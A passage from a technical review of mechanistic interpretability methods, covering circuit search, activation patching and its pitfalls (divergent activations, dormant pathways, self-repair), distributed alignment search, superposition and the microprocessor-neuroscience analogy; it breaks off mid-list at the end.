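If either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, as in the earlier OR circuit, corrupting each head separately misses both. Removing heads one by one, without restoring them, drops whichever of the two is tested first and keeps the other, which is now necessary. The resulting circuit works but omits one of the two heads that can produce the answer.

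Delta debugging does badly when many heads each contribute a little. Suppose eight heads each restore an eighth of the score, and a test counts as reproducing the behaviour if the score reaches 0.9. Even seven heads fall short, at 0.875. The search keeps adding heads to the set that doesn't reproduce the behaviour until only one is left, the head that would take the score past 0.9. Which head that is depends only on how the algorithm split the groups.

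Kramár and colleagues tried a version of group testing suited to numerical scores. They patched blocks of components together and searched first inside the blocks with the largest effects. This assumes that a block's effect is roughly the sum of its members' effects. If one member adds 1 to the metric and another subtracts 1, the block looks irrelevant, so the search reaches it late.

Ranking edges by gradient has a similar weakness because it scores each edge as if the others stayed the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared ACDC with EAP-IG, which scores edges using integrated gradients and keeps the highest-scoring ones. On a copying task in four Pythia models, ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size recovered 2% to 15%. EAP-IG may have done worse because the highest-scoring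 edges don't always connect into a complete path. But a variant of EAP-IG had the best average score on MIB, a broader benchmark, so the gap may be much smaller on other tasks.

### Circuits with proofs

Removing components one at a time until no single one can be removed can still leave unnecessary components. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates this with XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Suppose three components feed the values x₂, x₁ and x₁ into the XOR. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing any one component makes the output wrong for some inputs, but both copies of x₁ can be removed together without changing the output.

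Removing components repeatedly until every remaining one is essential can take on the order of n² tests for n components. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass of n tests is enough if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. They also prove that, under this condition, no group of the remaining components can be removed. The XOR example isn't monotonic, because x₂ works alone but fails when one copy of x₁ is added. Real language models may also violate the condition, since adding a harmful head, such as a Negative Name Mover, can make a circuit worse.

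Hadad and colleagues also address the problem that researchers normally test circuits on a limited number of examples. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's outputs, then checks that the two give nearly the same result for every input within a small distance of the examples. The search removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the results will still nearly match without it.

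They tested this on small image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, only 46.5% of the circuits found by ordinary sampling agreed with the full network throughout the region. On TaxiNet, a set of images for guiding aircraft along a taxiway, the figure was 9.5%. All of the verified circuits agreed, because the search rejected any removal it couldn't verify. They were only slightly larger, averaging 19 filters instead of 16 on CIFAR-10, but each took about 50 minutes to find instead of a fraction of a second. Current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

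Hadad and colleagues used a related proof to test circuits found by replacing everything outside the circuit with zeros or averages. When they allowed other replacement values that the network could produce, only 33% to 63% of the circuits passed, depending on the dataset and the replacement.

### Different circuits for the same mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether finding different circuits for two sets of prompts means that the model handles them differently. In their task, the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C, and has to predict D. They drew the tokens from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture of all four. Running ACDC three times for each of these five conditions on five Pythia models produced 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU-hours.

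Circuits had different edges whether they came from the same band or from different bands. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from the same band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined edges, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands.

They then added the edges found only for one band to the edges that all five conditions shared. In the largest model, the added edges helped on the other bands 97% as much as on the band they came from. In every model except the smallest, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy.

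Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the model has several interchangeable routes for the same computation. ACDC has to select among them, as it does with heads A and B, and a small change in the prompts can change which one it selects. They also trained small transformers to switch between copying and recalling a memorised answer, and the two behaviours used different components. The same tests detected that difference, so they can pick up some specialisation, but they could still have missed differences within a component or between token positions.

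The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide the problem. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, even those the search removed. In the largest model, evaluating the edges common to all conditions this way raised their accuracy by 85 percentage points.

Running the search several times and keeping only edges that recur is a simple remedy. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn it into a guarantee. They run a search on many random subsets of the examples and count how often it selects each component. They keep components that it selects in more than a fraction τ of the runs, exclude those that it rejects just as consistently, and leave the rest undecided. If each run drops each example with probability p, these decisions hold for any

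r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

changes to the set of examples, with high statistical confidence. For p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5, so adding, deleting or replacing up to five examples can't reverse a decision. On language tasks with GPT-2 small, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate.

The guarantee is only about stability, so a stable component may still be irrelevant to the behaviour. If every prompt uses the same sentence template, a component that responds only to the template could appear in nearly every run and pass the test.

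## How an overwritten activation can mislead

A network keeps running when a patch leaves it in an inconsistent state, whereas GCC in Zeller's experiments stopped with an error message. A researcher can write any 768 numbers into the residual stream of GPT-2 small, including a combination that no text would produce, and the model will still return a score for every token. If the patch was meant to make "John" the top answer and it does, the output doesn't show whether the model used its normal mechanism.

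### Activations that no input produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, studied divergent representations, which are activations that an intervention creates and that lie outside the model's natural states. In their simplest example, each activation has only two numbers. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r, with points at (r, 0) and (0, r) measured from the centre. A patch that takes the first number from the first point and the second number from the second point gives (r, r). This is √(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41r from the centre, so it lies outside the disc even though each number is normal by itself. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes.

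Copying the whole residual stream at one position avoids this problem for that vector, because the vector comes from a real run. But the model might never produce that vector together with the activations at the other positions.

Grant and colleagues also measured divergence for three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing an activation with an approximation built from learned features, and a version of distributed alignment search, described below. All three moved activations away from the natural distribution. Some divergence is harmless, so this doesn't invalidate the methods. If the next layer multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, and the patch adds an error v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the error doesn't change what the later layers receive.

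Divergence is pernicious when it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive, and that pathway affects the output. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that takes four numbers, a to d:

```
unit 1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
unit 2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)
unit 3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)
score  = unit 1 + unit 2 + unit 3
```

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. A positive score means class A. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The class A average minus the class B average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the patch adds this difference to each class B activation.

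| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the output from class B to class A. The first does so entirely through unit 3, which no natural input activates, while the second does so through unit 1, which a real class A input also uses.

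One suggested safeguard is to move the patched activation to the nearest weighted average of natural class A activations. This removes the false success, but in this network it also removes the other success, because both patched activations move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0. Averages of natural activations also aren't necessarily natural themselves.

A patch can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context value. The first patched activation still gives class A when the context value is below 0.75, but it gives class C when the value is 0.8. No natural input would give class C at that value. An experiment that used only low context values would not reveal this side effect.

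Divergence matters a great deal to someone who claims that the model normally uses the direction they patched. Someone who only wants to control the model's behaviour may not care how the patch works.

### Learning which direction to patch

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues developed from their interchange interventions, looks for a variable that the network may have spread over many neurons. In the simplest case the variable lies along one direction, a vector v of length 1. A patch changes the activation only along v:

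h_new = h_target + (v·h_source − v·h_target) v

The researcher decides what the model should answer when the variable takes its value from the source run. Gradient descent then adjusts v, with the model's weights frozen, to make that answer more likely over many pairs of prompts. The general version learns a change of coordinates, z = Wh, swaps the block of z assigned to one variable, and converts the result back. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs on which the patched model gives the intended answer.

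DAS can find variables that patching single neurons would miss. But the training rewards any direction that produces the right answer, including one the model doesn't normally use. (Limiting the search to linear maps also matters, since under some assumptions a flexible enough nonlinear map can match a network to any algorithm.)

### A dormant pathway in GPT-2

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can go wrong, using a network that copies its input x to its output:

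x → (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) → 2h₂ + h₃ = x

The first hidden unit varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if it were not. The third varies with the input and affects the output.

With x = 1 as the target and x = 5 as the source, patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input were 5, even though the patch leaves h₃ unchanged. The patch uses the difference in h₁ between the two inputs to change h₂, which changes the output.

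Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task. The layer 8 MLP lies between the S-Inhibition Heads, which send a position signal, and the Name Movers, which use it, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name position in the MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream just after it. They tested both directions on names and sentence templates outside the training set.

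| What they patched | Average drop in the logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the MLP's output matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the Name Movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

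A drop of 100% would make the two names' scores equal on average. Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, but patching the MLP's whole activation had almost none. Most of the direction's effect came from a component that can't affect the output by itself. The output matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output, which gives DAS many such components to choose from. DAS could even find an effective direction after Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, and that direction can't reflect anything the MLP learned in training.

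The evidence for the residual-stream direction was much stronger. Removing the part that the Name Movers do not read made little difference, and the S-Inhibition Heads write to this direction, as expected if it carries their signal.

The same problem affects fact editing. ROME, an editing method from Meng and colleagues, changes one MLP matrix so that the model completes, for example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate these edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL with a change along one direction, and the effect depended on the part of the change that the next matrix ignores. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the layer originally stored the fact.

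### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had helped develop DAS, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test of removing the ignored part also rejects good explanations. They applied the test to h₃, which everyone agrees carries the signal in the toy network. The output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃, so the part of the h₃ direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). In the example above, patching along h₃ gives 5, but by their calculation patching along (0, 0.4, 0.2) gives only 1.8.

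That calculation leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its reduced length, but the patching formula requires a vector of length 1. After rescaling, the patch gives 5 again, so h₃ passes the test. The dormant-pathway direction then passes too, because the part of it that affects the output points the same way. Without rescaling, both fail. So the toy network doesn't show that the test works. Makelov and colleagues also note that the two directions swap roles in rotated coordinates.

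The reply's broader point doesn't depend on this calculation. Natural activations vary in many directions that the next layer ignores, and a direction that faithfully tracks a variable will often include some of that variation. Wu and colleagues regard this as a fact about the geometry of representations rather than an illusion.

They also question the evidence from real models. The MLP patch changed at most 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a null result. They point out that a drop of about 50% in the logit difference can be trivial if the model was almost undecided, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a job, so a component is important if patching it consistently removes half of the model's preference. GPT-2 usually prefers the right name by about 33 to 1, so the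 near-tie is unrealistic for this task.

The criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction that always produces "Rome" meets that training goal even if it is unrelated to how the model stores locations, and it would probably fail on other facts.

The MLP might also contain two real signals about name position that normally cancel. Patching along one direction would separate them, but patching the whole layer would not. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they think it unlikely that signals would cancel almost exactly in every MLP layer where such directions exist, especially since the effect persists with random weights.

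The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the DAS experiment, they got 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP neurons, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. So both groups would reject the claim that this layer determines where the Name Movers attend, which a careless reader might infer from the 46.7%.

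### Planting pathways to test the tests

In an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain which successful patches used the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by planting hidden pathways in four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. A planted unit computes

ReLU(u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP layer and u is a chosen direction. They set b slightly above the largest value of u·x on any of their prompts. The unit therefore outputs 0 on all those prompts and doesn't change the model's answers, but a patch can push u·x past b and activate it. To find out whether a patch depended on the planted units, they switched the units off and checked whether the answer changed back.

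The main tasks were to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that". In all, Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, which varied the model, the task, the place patched and the kind of pathway, among other things. There were four kinds of pathway:

- new units that are silent on natural prompts;
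- an extra input to one existing neuron;
- an extra input spread over 64 neurons;
- an extra input spread over 128 neurons, with each neuron kept within its natural range.

In the in-range case, each neuron's value is normal and only the combination is unnatural, as with the point outside the disc.

They first tried to spot wrong-mechanism successes by measuring how unusual the patched activation was. One measure was the distance to the nearest natural activation. Another, local PCA, fits a flat surface through the 30 nearest natural activations and measures the patched activation's distance to that surface. A third, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction.

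Their own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, examines later layers instead. The researcher first records each later MLP neuron's range of values on natural prompts that lead to a given answer. After a patch produces that answer, the researcher reruns the patched model with every later neuron clamped to its range and measures how much of the answer's lead disappears. The score is that loss divided by the typical lead on natural prompts. Suppose "she" leads by 4 logits after the patch and by only 1 after clamping. If the typical natural lead is 3, the score is (4 − 1)/3 = 1. A variant first moves each layer's activations onto a surface fitted through nearby natural ones.

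The table shows the range of AUROCs, across models and tasks, for distinguishing successes that came through a planted pathway from genuine ones. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

| Measure | Pathways visible in single neurons | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour or local PCA at the patched site | 0.21 to 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance at the patched site | 0.28 to 0.82 | 0.30 to 0.68 |
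| Clamping later neurons | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.39 to 0.94 |
| Fitting to nearby natural activations, then clamping | 0.82 to 0.99 | 0.48 to 0.90 |

On the pronoun task, nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distances scored below chance for every model (0.21 to 0.46). Successes through planted pathways were closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, while genuine successes often need a larger change.

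This casts doubt on software that judges patches by distance. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a library for reward models, which score answers when developers train language models. The library measures the Mahalanobis distance of a patched activation from natural activations, and labels a distant one harmless if its effect on the score is small and pernicious if the effect is large. Liu and Chen didn't test this rule or any reward models, but their results suggest that dangerous patches close to natural activations are common when hidden pathways exist. The rule would treat those patches as safe.

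Clamping worked well for pathways visible in single neurons, partly because of how the test was set up. Clamping a silent unit to its natural range holds it at 0, which is almost the same as switching the pathway off. The in-range case is the more informative test, and it remains unsolved. Clamping scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. The variant scored 0.73 to 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's "is" or "are" task, but only 0.48 on Qwen's pronoun task and 0.57 on GPT-2's.

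### How often DAS finds a hidden pathway

Liu and Chen also used planted pathways to test whether DAS selects the model's own mechanism over a planted one when both are available. On the pronoun task, with pathways visible in single neurons, DAS mostly selected the planted ones, whose units supplied more than half of the answer's lead in 81% to 100% of successes, averaged over configurations. On the "is" or "are" task, the planted units supplied that much in at most 7% of successes for GPT-2 but 47% to 76% for Qwen.

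They then barred DAS from the part of the activation space that carries most of the genuine signal, but it still succeeded on 8% to 26% of the pronoun examples, mostly through the planted units. A high accuracy score alone therefore can't show that DAS has found the model's own variable.

A training penalty for pushing later layers away from their natural activations helped a lot in GPT-2. On the pronoun task, it cut the share of successes that relied on visible planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. It didn't fix restricted DAS, whose remaining successes still came almost entirely from planted pathways.

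A planted pathway doesn't show how often an overwritten activation misleads, so Liu and Chen also ran the clamping test on the original models. They counted a success as failing the test if it lost more than a typical natural lead. With ordinary patching and unrestricted DAS, at most 0.8% of successes failed in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none failed in Qwen. Restricted DAS succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B when they excluded only the largest component of the variation, and none of these successes failed.

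Qwen was the exception on the "is" or "are" task, where 49 of 154 successes of restricted DAS failed the test with one component excluded and 47 of 155 failed with four excluded, about 30% each time. All these failures were at the final token and involved neurons that are normally active but had gone outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they can't confirm that the mechanism is wrong without planted units.

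The low figures for ordinary methods are only partly reassuring. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathway was visible in single neurons, but at most 2.6% when all neurons stayed in range. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final position, so it could miss a pathway that runs through attention.

### When later components compensate

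Another weakness of clamping is that later components may react to it. Networks tend to compensate for a missing component, which is called self-repair. If a head normally adds 3 to the logit difference, and another head adds an extra 2.5 when the first is missing, removing the first lowers the difference by only 0.5, so a researcher could easily conclude that the first head hardly matters.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small are the best-known example. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured each head's contribution with and without the Name Movers. When they ablated the Name Movers, the contribution of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2, which normally lowers the logit difference by 0.36, raised it by 0.24. Head 10.7, a Negative Name Mover, also switched from harmful to helpful.

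But three other heads from the backup group, 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, contributed about the same whether or not the Name Movers were present. So Wang and colleagues' label covers heads that behave quite differently, and a head can look like a Name Mover without substituting for one.

Programs have backups too, such as a second server that takes over when the first fails, and a programmer can usually find the branch in the code that switches between them. In a transformer, the only way to find a backup head is to remove what it backs up and look for changes.

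### Effects that depend on everything else

Self-repair is one case of interaction, in which the effect of a component depends on the state of the rest of the network. Write Y(component, rest) for the metric, with each part either clean or corrupted. Patching in the two directions measures two different effects:

```
noising     = Y(clean, clean)   − Y(corrupted, clean)
denoising   = Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)
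interaction = noising − denoising
```

In the earlier AND circuit, noising A has an effect of 1 and denoising it has an effect of 0, so the interaction is 1. In the OR circuit, the interaction is −1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculated the interaction for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. Name Mover 9.9 had the largest denoising effect, 2.575, but its interaction was −2.281, so its noising effect was only 0.294, the twelfth largest.

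The opposite happened with the heads that detect repeated names. All nine of the Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads ranked in the top 26 with noising, but only one did with denoising. Restoring one of these heads in a prompt without a repeated name does little, because the heads that use its signal lack the other inputs they need.

For a smooth metric, the interaction equals

δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_R

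where δ_M is how far the patch moves the component's output, δ_R is how far the change of prompt moves everything that bypasses the component, and H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives. If the later layers simply added the two changes, H̄ would be zero and so would the interaction. Otherwise, doubling the size of a patch roughly doubles the interaction, as long as H̄ stays about the same. The measurements fit this. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved six heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted values, the interaction grew approximately in proportion to the distance.

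Similar prompts therefore give more consistent results. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. For the John and Mary task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15.

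However, a small change to the prompt can also hide part of the mechanism. With swapped names, none of the four Induction Heads ranked in the top 26 under noising, although one ranked second with unrelated names. The swapped prompt still repeats a name, so detecting the repetition matters less to the comparison.

Groups of heads can also interact. Ablating the 26 heads of Wang's circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact and subtract 1.08 when it is ablated. Nobody could have predicted this reversal from scores for individual heads, and testing every combination of heads is impossible.

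### Controls for a patching experiment

Patching in both directions is the control that takes the least compute, because the clean and corrupted runs already exist and calculating a component's interaction takes only one more patched run. If the interaction is large, a single importance score is misleading, and the researcher should report both effects and the prompts used. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend treating the interaction as information about a component's role instead of trying to eliminate it. However, the interaction doesn't reveal every backup. Head 10.2 had an interaction of only −0.07, and its role became clear only when they removed the Name Movers as well. Components that seem to do the same job therefore need testing together.

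A direction learned by DAS needs more checks. Makelov and colleagues advise searching in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers contribute at a position has to pass through it. Wu and colleagues insist on training with many examples and testing on separate ones. Other useful checks are patching the whole component for comparison, finding which earlier components write to the direction, and repeating the search with random weights. Removing the part of the direction that the next layer ignores is also worth trying, but a weaker effect is only a reason to investigate further and doesn't prove an illusion.

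Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence that affects later layers, and testing the same patch in different contexts. They also tried training DAS to keep patched activations close to the average of natural ones with the same variable values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a mild version of this training reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. But they warn that smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and Liu and Chen's distance results support this.

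A more direct check is to hold later neurons within their natural ranges and see whether the patched model still gives the same answer. This requires a set of ordinary prompts to measure the ranges and an extra forward pass for each patch. A researcher can learn what the check can miss in a particular model by planting a few pathways in a copy of it, including some that stay within those ranges, and counting how many the check detects.

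## What a complete record of activations leaves unexplained

A researcher who avoids all these traps when overwriting activations still has to know what the values mean, which even a complete activation cache doesn't show.

### What a debugger knows about a variable

Suppose a programmer pauses a program and the debugger prints `count = 5`. Memory holds only four bytes, 05 00 00 00. The debugger finds the name in the symbol table, and it reads the bytes as 5 because the compiler recorded that the variable is a 32-bit integer. Read as a floating-point number, the same bytes would be about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

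Companies often strip these records from software before they ship it. An analyst then has only the bytes and the instructions that use them, for example:

```
add  dword [0x4a10], 1
cmp  dword [0x4a10], 10
jl   0x1000
```

The processor's manual defines all three instructions. They add one to the number at 0x4a10, compare it with 10, and jump back if it is still smaller, so the number is a loop counter. The analyst can find out what it counts by looking at the rest of the loop, which might open a file or print a message. Programs contain many such clues because they handle different kinds of values differently. For example, integer and floating-point addition are separate instructions, and a value that the program uses as an address has to be a pointer.

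A network's arithmetic is as well defined as a program's, but it reveals less about what the values represent. The same few operations apply to the whole residual stream, whether a part tracks the language of the text or the position of a name.

Olah gives the example of `y = x + 5`, which is meaningless to anyone who doesn't know what x and y are. Reverse engineers also have to decide where one variable ends and the next begins, because memory is a long row of bytes. This is usually easy, because programs rarely scatter the bits of one value across memory. Processors work most efficiently on whole bytes and simple blocks of them.

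The residual stream has no such boundaries. Suppose one number in it tracks how French the text is and another tracks whether a noun is plural, and on some input they are 3 and 1. Rotating these two coordinates by 45 degrees gives (3 − 1)/√2 = 1.41 and (3 + 1)/√2 = 2.83. If R is the rotation and the next layer multiplies by W, then changing W to WRᵀ gives

(WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh

so, leaving aside the rescaling steps, the rotated network computes exactly the same outputs. A cache from it would be just as complete, but neither number would track French or plurals by itself.

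Olah argues that neurons are a partial exception. An activation function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with single neurons, much as a processor that works on bytes encourages programmers to group information in bytes. He calls this a privileged basis. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Olah sees this as the main obstacle. He would expect a program written as one giant function to be hard to understand, but he finds it terrifying to imagine a program whose memory doesn't divide into coherent variables.

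### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A small example has three features and two neurons. Give the features three directions, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation h is the sum of the directions of whichever features are present. A later layer estimates feature i as ReLU(dᵢ·h).

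| Features present | Activation | Estimate of 1 | Estimate of 2 | Estimate of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when only one feature is present at a time. If each of the three features appears independently on 1% of inputs, two or more appear together on about one input in 3,400, so the network can represent a third feature with a few errors.

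Reading the neurons one at a time would be confusing, because each responds to more than one feature. The first rises for feature 1 and falls for features 2 and 3. The second ignores feature 1 and moves in opposite directions for features 2 and 3. Rotating the axes doesn't help, because two axes can't line up with three directions. Even for someone who knows the directions, the record is ambiguous, since (0, 0) can mean that no features are present or that all three are. A researcher has to add an assumption, usually that few features are present at once, and then train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to look for directions that fit that assumption.

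Cammarata doubts that real networks use superposition much. In 2019, he and Olah found the circuit that introduced the idea, in the image model InceptionV1. A car feature appeared to spread across unrelated dog neurons, and they thought the network was storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network reads that combination, and that he knows of no second published circuit of the same kind. He attributes the messiness of InceptionV1's last layer to the model's architecture. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, he finds 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

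He explains most of the remaining cases as neurons that grow offshoots during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who had watched that neuron develop could explain a high value on it, but someone who knew only its latest examples might call it polysemantic.

The dispute is not settled. Cammarata reports that in 2023, raters at Anthropic could form no hypothesis about the median neuron of a small model, and a project he had started at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. His 90% figure may be higher because of better tools and newer models, but it may also reflect a looser idea of what counts as one job. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports two sceptical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more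 than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

### A processor with nothing hidden

Many neuroscientists believe that data is the main thing they lack. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this belief on a microprocessor, because they already knew how it worked and could collect all the data they wanted from it.

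Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari games console. A team of enthusiasts had stripped the packaging off the chip with acid, photographed it under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Their simulator gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 GB of data per second. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it, and treated each game as a behaviour of the chip.

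They also said in advance what a satisfying explanation would contain. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends values from its registers to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Electrical engineering students learn all of this, so it's easy to check whether an analysis has found any of it.

In the best-known experiment from "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time permanently on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

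| Effect of the damage | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still started | 1,565 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

The 186 transistors in the second row carry out simple functions, such as part of an addition, and have no connection with any particular game. Jonas and Kording call it grossly misleading to describe them as Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors. A transistor might be necessary for Donkey Kong alone because, of the three games, only Donkey Kong happens to use a certain operation before its first frame. Testing other games would probably produce a different list.

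The type of damage may matter too. A transistor stuck in the "on" position can disrupt circuits that would work without it. Similarly, setting an attention head to zero can do more than remove its information.

The other methods did little better:

- Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn. The five that Jonas and Kording display have no direct role in setting brightness, and the correlation probably reflects different stages of the game.
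- An analysis of the wiring sorted transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type.
- A method that infers influence from timing correctly found that the decoder affects the status bits. In Pitfall, it missed the influence of the accumulator, a register that holds results, on the other registers.
- Compressing the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six patterns recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real, but knowing about them doesn't explain how the processor computes anything.

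### Looking for an adder

A computer engineer would start with a guess about what the chip computes, and Jonas and Kording largely accept this criticism of their method. They write that they could have searched for adders if they had used the knowledge that processors contain them. They also concede that they would have learned much more from damaging transistors if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running, because a whole game mixes many operations.

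In an experiment along those lines, an investigator might write a program that adds two bytes, run it on all 65,536 pairs, and look for a wire that is on exactly when both numbers are odd, which is when adding their lowest bits produces a carry. They would then force the wire on while the chip computes 1 + 2. A carry into the second bit is worth 2, so if the wire transmits the carry, the answer should be 5 instead of 3.

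This uses the same access to the same chip, but it tests a prediction that could easily fail, as interchange interventions do in networks. Activation patching also allows a closer comparison than the games do, because its two prompts can differ by a single name, while Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ in almost everything. The transistor study is therefore a better argument against ranking components by the damage their removal causes than against patching in general.

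Jonas and Kording agree that brains are very different from processors, but they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain, which is harder to measure and has many more kinds of parts. Biologists outside neuroscience have taken the warning seriously. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of single-cell research, compares the study of gene regulation to the microprocessor experiment and looks to large-scale measurement combined with large-scale perturbation. But Jonas and Kording had perturbed every transistor on their chip, so perturbation will probably not be enough without a hypothesis about what the genes are doing.

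### A map that fits any algorithm

Having a hypothesis creates the risk of finding support for it everywhere. Distributed alignment search, described earlier, uses a linear map φ to change coordinates, swaps a variable between runs in those coordinates, and converts the result back with φ⁻¹. But causal abstraction, the theory behind the method, doesn't require φ to be linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction the test means nothing. For any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions, some φ makes every replacement produce exactly the answer that the algorithm predicts. The conditions are:

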